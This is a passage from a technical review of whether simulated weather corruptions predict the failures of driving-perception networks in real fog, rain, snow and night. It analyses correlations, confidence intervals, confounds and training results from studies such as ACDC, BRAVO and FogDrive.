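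4. The token then controls how the network combines these features, so it can rely on the lidar more on a clear night than in daytime fog.

The token has two limits. It comes from the camera, so the sensor that degrades most in the dark also determines how much the model relies on the others. There is also only one token for the whole image, although a headlight may blind the camera in just one corner, and fog affects distant cars more than near ones. A successor, DGFusion, adds local tokens that take distance into account.

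The winning team, wg, started from CAFuser's published weights and simplified the network. Its entry scored 5 points below CAFuser over all conditions, so the competition didn't improve on the existing method.

CAFuser's 18-point lead over Mask2Former at night does not measure how much its extra sensors contribute. Wang and colleagues state that the methods also differ in architecture, pretraining and fusion strategy, and that the teams used different hardware, image sizes and starting weights. CAFuser already leads by 10 points by day, which could come from the extra sensors or from a better network. The challenge did not include a camera-only CAFuser, which would show what the sensors add, or a version with all the sensors but no condition token, which would show whether the network needs to know the weather to use them.

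## Whether simulated weather predicts failures in real weather

Each real bad-weather image takes hours to label, while images with simulated corruptions keep their existing labels. If models ranked the same way on simulated and real bad weather, researchers could skip much of the driving and labelling. Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether the rankings match for semantic segmentation in 2025.

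### The case for simulation

Agnihotri and colleagues took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and scored each one on ACDC and on Cityscapes-C, with its 15 common corruptions at severity 3. They measured how closely the two scores went together with the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $x_i$ is the mIoU of network $i$ on the corrupted images, $y_i$ is its mIoU on the real ones, and the bars mark averages over all networks. If the points lie exactly on a rising line, $r$ is 1. If there is no linear relationship, it is 0.

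Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.759 between networks' mean mIoU over all 15 simulated corruptions and their mIoU on ACDC. The correlation was slightly higher when they used each network's score on its worst corruption instead of the mean. Results were similar when they replaced mIoU with the share of correct pixels (correlations of 0.688 to 0.767) or with that share averaged over classes (0.782 to 0.858). They conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones, so researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. In one place they limit this claim to comparing models with each other.

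Agnihotri and colleagues also paired individual corruptions with ACDC's conditions. Scores under simulated snow had a correlation of 0.867 with scores in real snow, although the two look quite different to a person. The correlation was only 0.349 between simulated and real fog, and only 0.270 between the brightness corruption and night. Simulated frost predicted scores in real fog better than simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. They suggest that frost's half-transparent layer of ice crystals may affect a network somewhat as fog does.

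The researchers accept that simulated fog and brightness changes are poor substitutes for the real conditions. They tested only one severity level. They used no corruptions that account for depth, but plan to add them. Depth could matter for fog in particular, because the commonly used fog corruption ignores distance. The study has no corruption that corresponds directly to ACDC's rain images.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, a larger benchmark from the same group, makes the same claim more strongly, counting even the weak correlations for fog and brightness as support for using simulation instead of real recordings. Its detection half has only simulated corruptions, so it does not compare simulated and real conditions for detectors.

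### Similar rankings, different losses

A correlation compares the order and spacing of the scores. It doesn't show whether the losses are the same size, as these invented scores illustrate:

| Network | Clear | Simulated fog | Real fog | Loss in simulated fog | Loss in real fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 74 | 65 | 35 | 9 | 39 |
| C | 78 | 70 | 40 | 8 | 38 |

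The correlation between the networks' scores in simulated and real fog is exactly 1 here. A developer choosing among the three networks would correctly pick C from either test. But if the car needs a score of at least 50 in fog, all three meet that requirement in simulated fog and none meets it in real fog.

DeepLabv3+ is a rough real example. With the Xception-71 backbone, Kamann and Rother measured 64.1 in simulated fog and 18.8 in simulated snow, averaged over the severity levels. In ACDC's real weather, a DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes scored 45.7 in fog and 42.0 in snow. The backbones may differ, but the MobileNet-V2 version showed a similar gap in simulation, with 47.4 in fog and 13.7 in snow. Someone with only the simulated scores would expect snow to do serious damage and fog to do little, but the real scores are less than four points apart. Snow also has the highest correlation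 of any pair, so simulation can give a good ranking and still badly misestimate the damage.

A failure that all networks share doesn't lower the correlation either. For example, the Cityscapes-trained networks that Sakaridis and colleagues tested all failed on open terrain in snow, and the largest difference between any two of them on this class changes mIoU by only 0.2 points. Simulated snow doesn't reveal this failure, but it could still rank the networks correctly.

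### How certain the correlations are

The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes. Some appear at two image sizes, but a second run of the same network adds little independent evidence. For $n$ independent networks, the usual 95% confidence interval comes from transforming the correlation:

$$\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

and transforming both ends back with tanh. A correlation can also be turned into the chance that simulation picks the better of two networks, which is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$ if both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed. Guessing would be right half the time.

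| Simulated test | Real test (ACDC) | Correlation | 95% interval for 26 networks | Chance of picking the better network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

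The intervals for fog and brightness include zero, so these two corruptions may have no predictive value. The intervals for snow and fog don't overlap, so the difference between them is fairly convincing. Frost's lead over fog is less certain. Pairing 15 corruptions with four real conditions gives 60 pairs, so a high value for one unexpected pair could easily be chance.

The 26 networks are also not fully independent. Six are sizes of SegFormer, five are sizes of InternImage, five are versions of Mask2Former, and nine are DeepLabV3, DeepLabV3+ or PSPNet with three backbones each. The last is U-Net. If each of these seven architectures counted as one observation, the interval for the overall correlation would run from 0.01 to 0.96. That interval is too wide, because networks that share an architecture still add some information, but the intervals in the table are too narrow.

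The difference between older and newer designs could account for much of the correlation. Twelve of the networks have older convolutional backbones, and fourteen have transformers or InternImage. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found that the newer group is more robust to corruptions. If that group also does better on ACDC, the overall correlation will be high even if simulation doesn't help developers choose between two newer networks, which is the choice they usually face. Calculating the correlation within each group would show whether it holds without the difference between groups.

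### Whether clean accuracy explains the link

A network that is better on clear images may be better in all conditions. In the invented table above, the clear scores of 70, 74 and 78 predict the order in real fog just as well as the simulated scores. The simulated test would then be unnecessary for ranking the networks.

Agnihotri and colleagues don't correct for clean accuracy. The standard correction is the partial correlation

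$$r_{xy\cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

where $c$ is the clean score. Suppose clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.85 with both the simulated and the real scores. The overall correlation of 0.759 then shrinks to 0.13, and simulation adds almost nothing. If clean accuracy has a correlation of only 0.5 with each, 0.68 remains.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* is imprecise about one of these values. In its text, it describes "some correlation" between the clean score and the worst corrupted score for segmentation networks on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, but in its summary table it calls the correlation strong.

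The brightness scores hardly predicted the night scores, which suggests that clean accuracy isn't the whole explanation. Brightness is one of the mildest corruptions, so a network's score under it should stay fairly close to its clean score. Clean accuracy therefore probably doesn't predict the night scores well either.

ACDC's first results, from 2021, are more direct evidence. HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes, while the older DeepLabv2 scored 65.1 on the Cityscapes validation set, according to Sakaridis and colleagues. On ACDC, however, HRNet did worse than both DeepLabv2 and RefineNet, another older network. Compared with DeepLabv2, HRNet was better in fog, almost level in rain, 5.1 points behind in snow and 9.5 points behind at night.

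A high clean score was thus a poor guide for these networks. Agnihotri and colleagues' tests can't show whether simulated corruptions would have revealed HRNet's weakness, because their 26 networks include neither HRNet nor RefineNet. Of the five Cityscapes-trained networks in the 2021 comparison, they tested only DeepLabv3+.

Robustness to corruptions may not carry over well even between sets of ordinary photographs. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* compared networks trained and tested on Cityscapes with the same designs trained and tested on ADE20K. Scores on clean images were highly correlated between the two datasets, but the worst scores on corrupted images were only weakly correlated.

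### The camera and the streets change too

Cityscapes-C has the same camera and streets as Cityscapes, while ACDC has a different camera and different streets. Agnihotri and colleagues describe the regions and scenes as similar, but this doesn't account for the different camera.

Sakaridis and colleagues mounted ACDC's camera in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. The fog, rain and snow images may therefore include reflections, dirt or drops on the glass that the matching clear images don't have. The team also kept only the parts of each drive where the weather was intense, and picked complex and varied scenes. ACDC is probably harder than an average foggy or snowy journey, which matters when comparing the drop in performance on it with a drop in simulation.

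The change of camera could raise the correlation. Eleven of the 15 corruptions are noise, blur and digital effects such as compression, which have more to do with cameras than with weather. A network that handles them well might also adjust better to ACDC's camera, and would then score higher on ACDC without being any better in fog. The overall correlation of 0.759 would then partly reflect how well networks adjust to a new camera.

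The labelled clear images in the revised ACDC would allow a stricter test of whether simulated corruptions predict how much each network's performance drops from clear to bad-weather images. If the corruptions did predict this, the case for using them would be much stronger.

### Training on fog, testing in fog

Training gives another way to compare simulated and real weather. If simulated fog contains the same difficulties as real fog, practising on it should help in real fog. Sakaridis and colleagues tested several RefineNet-based networks on ACDC, each trained or adapted with different images:

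| Network | Additional training | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefineNet | None | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| SFSU | Computed fog | 45.6 | 29.5 | 51.6 | 41.4 |
| CMAda | Computed and real fog | 51.2 | 32.0 | 53.4 | 47.6 |
| DMAda | Real images from day towards night | 50.7 | 32.7 | 54.9 | 48.9 |
| GCMA | Dark Zurich and Cityscapes in darker styles | 52.4 | 42.9 | 58.0 | 53.8 |
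| MGCDA | Dark Zurich and Cityscapes in darker styles | 45.9 | 40.8 | 54.2 | 50.5 |

The first three rows seem to show that computed fog is useless in real fog and that the improvement comes from real fog images. Training on computed fog alone lowered the score by 0.8 points, while adding real fog images brought it to 4.8 points above the original network's.

CMAda's gain doesn't have to come from learning about fog. DMAda adapted to night and had no fog training, yet it gained 4.3 points in fog, almost as much as CMAda. GCMA, also a night method, beat CMAda. CMAda's gain could come from more varied real images, from training on predicted labels, or from adapting to the camera and streets, since Foggy Zurich, Dark Zurich and ACDC were all recorded with GoPro cameras in Switzerland.

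The other columns support this. CMAda improved nearly as much in snow as in fog, and DMAda improved more in snow than at night. But familiarity with the camera and streets can't explain all the results, because MGCDA used the same recordings as GCMA and scored 6.5 points lower in fog.

The small average change from computed fog also hides larger changes in individual classes:

| Class (IoU in ACDC fog) | RefineNet | Computed fog | Computed and real fog | Adapted to night |
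| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 64.4 | 72.3 | 81.7 | 75.5 |
| Open terrain | 35.4 | 43.7 | 51.3 | 38.6 |
| Vegetation | 71.1 | 58.0 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
| Sky | 93.9 | 77.9 | 95.3 | 96.3 |
| Person | 27.4 | 28.6 | 36.9 | 35.5 |
| Rider | 19.2 | 5.3 | 12.7 | 26.8 |

Training on simulated fog raised the network's scores on road and open terrain by about 8 points each, but lowered them by 13 to 16 points on vegetation, sky and riders, which more than cancelled the gains. The same network also did worse on sky and vegetation in real snow, scoring 14.3 and 8.9 points below RefineNet. The network may have learned a false cue about pale areas of the image from the simulated fog, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

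Simulated fog did help RefineNet on Foggy Driving, so its value can evidently depend on the real fog images in the test set. A fairer comparison on ACDC would give several networks equal amounts of training on clear images, simulated fog and real fog, all from the same camera.

### Rankings from rendered streets, and the BRAVO challenge

Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight adaptation methods on ACDC. The methods' rankings on rendered street images, from the video game GTA5 or the SYNTHIA dataset, were also poor predictors of their rankings on ACDC.

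All eight methods used the same DeepLabv2-based network, so differences in architecture couldn't create a correlation the way they might among the 26 networks. But with only eight methods, even a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.7. The result is also more about rendered streets in general than about simulated weather.

The BRAVO challenge tested networks on real and simulated conditions together. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, report on nearly 100 submissions. The test images came in six subsets:

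| Subset | Images |
| --- | --- |
| ACDC | Real fog, night, rain and snow |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Real scenes with objects rarely found on roads |
| Simulated raindrops | 500 Cityscapes images with drops on the lens |
| Simulated flares | 308 Cityscapes images with bright lens flares |
| Inserted objects | 656 Cityscapes images with unfamiliar objects added |
| Changed surroundings | 329 Cityscapes images with random road and sidewalk backgrounds |

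Vu and colleagues found that results on the different subsets correlated to varying degrees. This fits the wide range that Agnihotri and colleagues found for single corruptions. The simulated raindrops and flares reproduce only some of the effects in ACDC's rain and night images, where the whole scene is wet or dark.

The challenge's first track allowed training only on Cityscapes. The winning team used DINOv2 with a very simple decoder. To measure the effect of pretraining, the team compared two networks of the same size. Averaged over all subsets except SegmentMeIfYouCan, the network pretrained with DINOv2 scored 66.5 mIoU and the one pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet scored 44.9. The average covers both real and simulated images, so it doesn't show whether DINOv2 pretraining helped equally on both.

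BRAVO also scored how well a network's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The winning team's most accurate version used a Mask2Former decoder and reached 78.2 mIoU, compared with 77.6 for the same backbone with the simple decoder. But a confidence cut-off that kept 95% of the correct pixels also kept 63.6% of the wrong ones with Mask2Former, and only 37.6% with the simple decoder. So even if a simulated test ranks networks correctly by mIoU, the top-ranked network could still be too often confident when it is wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues didn't compare confidence.

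In the second track, teams could add other datasets, including real images from BDD100K and rendered ones from SHIFT. The best entry scored 62.6 on BRAVO's combined index, compared with 77.9 for the best entry in the Cityscapes-only track. The extra data may not have caused the lower score, because the teams used different networks, but Vu and colleagues were surprised that it didn't help.

### Fog inside a simulator

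SHIFT is a 2022 dataset from the driving simulator CARLA. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) write in *FogDrive* that it has more than 2.5 million frames and varies the weather continuously instead of in fixed steps. Unlike their own dataset, it doesn't show each scene at several known fog densities.

FogDrive, from July 2026, has 666 CARLA scenes of 20 seconds each, half of them at night. Each scene has a clear version and three foggy ones, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. Traffic and camera position are identical in all four. Panwar and colleagues added fog to the camera images with the Foggy Synscapes method and to the lidar data with the 2021 simulation by Hahner and colleagues.

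They trained the detector YOLOv8 on clear images, then tested it on fog, with and without first removing the fog from the test images. They also trained a separate detector at each density. These are the mAP scores for vehicles at an overlap of 0.5:

| Detector | Clear | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on clear images | 69.2 | 56.1 | 45.9 | 27.2 |
| The same, after the best dehazing method | – | 62.7 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
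| Trained on fog of that density | – | 69.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

Without dehazing, the detector trained on clear images lost 19% of its score in the lightest fog and 61% in the densest. Training on fog recovered all of the loss at the two lighter densities and 89% at the highest. Panwar and colleagues explain that light fog hides none of the labelled vehicles, which are all within 100 m, and removes distracting background texture.

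Training on simulated fog has helped much less in real fog than in simulated fog, both for RefineNet on ACDC and for the lidar detectors of Hahner and colleagues. FogDrive's training and test images use the same fog formula, so a detector can score well by learning the look that formula produces.

The simulator could also make untrained detectors look worse than they would on a real road. FogDrive takes its labels from the clear scene, so in the densest fog a car 90 m away counts as missed even if nobody could see it. ACDC doesn't score anything that its annotators couldn't identify, so the two datasets measure somewhat different losses even in equally dense fog. FogDrive's night scenes are also a problem because the fog formula is meant for daytime.

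Dehazing an image so that it looks right to a person, or closely matches the clear original pixel by pixel, doesn't necessarily help a detector. A dehazing network trained on FogDrive produced images much closer to the clear originals than a simple 2009 method did. But the detector did no better with the network's images, and it did slightly worse in light and dense fog.

Panwar and colleagues also trained 3D detectors on either a single fog density or a mixture of densities. Detectors trained on the mixture scored higher in five of the six comparisons. The exception was dense fog with a detector that combines lidar and cameras. They chose the best saved version of each detector by its score on the same test data, so small differences between the training sets may not be reliable.

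Adding radar to a camera and lidar detector raised its score by about one point at each fog density in FogDrive. This can't show how radar performs in real fog, because FogDrive leaves the radar data unchanged, on the grounds that radar waves are far longer than fog droplets are wide. The FogDrive paper warns that any result from FogDrive needs checking on real measurements before anyone relies on it in real fog.

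### Matching simulated weather to real weather

Instead of using a fixed severity, a researcher can adjust the simulation until it does as much damage as real weather. Fursa and colleagues did this for a detector that finds traffic cones on a racetrack. They first measured its mAP on 3,058 real images:

| Conditions | mAP | Conditions | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, overcast | 79.3 | Late afternoon | 63.9 |
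| Very light drops on the lens | 79.6 | Sunset | 27.3 |
| Light drops | 76.3 | Dusk | 4.3 |
| Moderate drops | 73.0 | Night | 1.0 |
| Heavy drops | 58.7 | | |

The researchers sprayed the drops onto the lens in good weather, so these tests contain no wet scenery. The late afternoon and night recordings were only 20 minutes apart on a winter's day, but the detector, which had been trained on daylight images, had become useless by the night recording.

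Fursa and colleagues then darkened clear images, or added artificial drops, until the detector's score matched the one measured in real conditions. Each simulated strength can therefore be described by a real condition, such as "as bad as sunset", which is more meaningful than a label like "severity 3". But they matched only one detector's average score, and that detector could miss different cones in simulated and real conditions. They also noticed that, in very low light, objects had sharper edges in their simulator than in real camera images. A proper test would keep the settings fixed and check whether they also predict how much a second detector's score drops.

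Another way is to match simulated images to real ones by appearance. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its simulated rain and snow against real photographs. It uses two appearance measures for rain and two for snow, and requires every severity level to fall within the range of the middle 80% of real images. This rules out weather that is obviously too weak or too strong but, as the paper notes, doesn't test whether models rank the same way in simulated and real weather.

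*CrowdCC* also keeps corruptions that give similar rankings, because different faults can produce the same ranking and need different remedies. For the same reason, even if the correlation between frost and real fog is genuine, training on frosted images may not solve the problems a network has in fog.

Generated weather, in which a network learns the look of rain or darkness from photographs, can capture more than a simple formula. CycleGAN's night images, for example, accounted for most of MGCDA's gain on Dark Zurich. But images that help in training aren't necessarily reliable for testing. Researchers could check this directly with ACDC by turning its labelled clear images into night images, scoring networks on them, and comparing the mistakes with those in the real night images of the same places.

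### Failures by condition

The table compares failures in real recordings with failures in simulation. A failure may be listed under "only" because nobody has looked for it in the other setting.

| Condition | Seen in both | Seen only in real data | Seen only in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog, camera | Networks miss distant, low-contrast objects | Large losses remain after training on computed fog | Training on fog removes nearly all of the loss |
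| Fog, lidar | False points appear near the car and distant objects disappear | Some pulses return nothing at all | None identified |
| Night | Detectors miss more objects as the light fades | Networks label dark sky as another class | The brightness corruption overexposes the whole image |
| Rain, camera | Drops on the lens hide or distort objects | Networks fail on sidewalks, with HRNet at 6.7 IoU | Detection falls by about 15% in rendered rain, but hardly at all on BDD100K's rainy images |
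| Rain, lidar | Detectors receive fewer points per vehicle | Points go missing in irregular patches | Random deletion thins the whole scan evenly |
| Snow, camera | Segmentation scores fall, with similar rankings of networks | Networks confuse snow-covered road and sidewalk, and miss snow-covered grass | DeepLabv3+ falls below 20 mIoU |
| Snow, lidar | Flakes produce false points and hide objects | Lying snow changes the shape of the ground | None identified |
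| New city | Not applicable to weather corruptions | Detectors draw boxes of the wrong size, and networks miss unfamiliar scooters | Not applicable |
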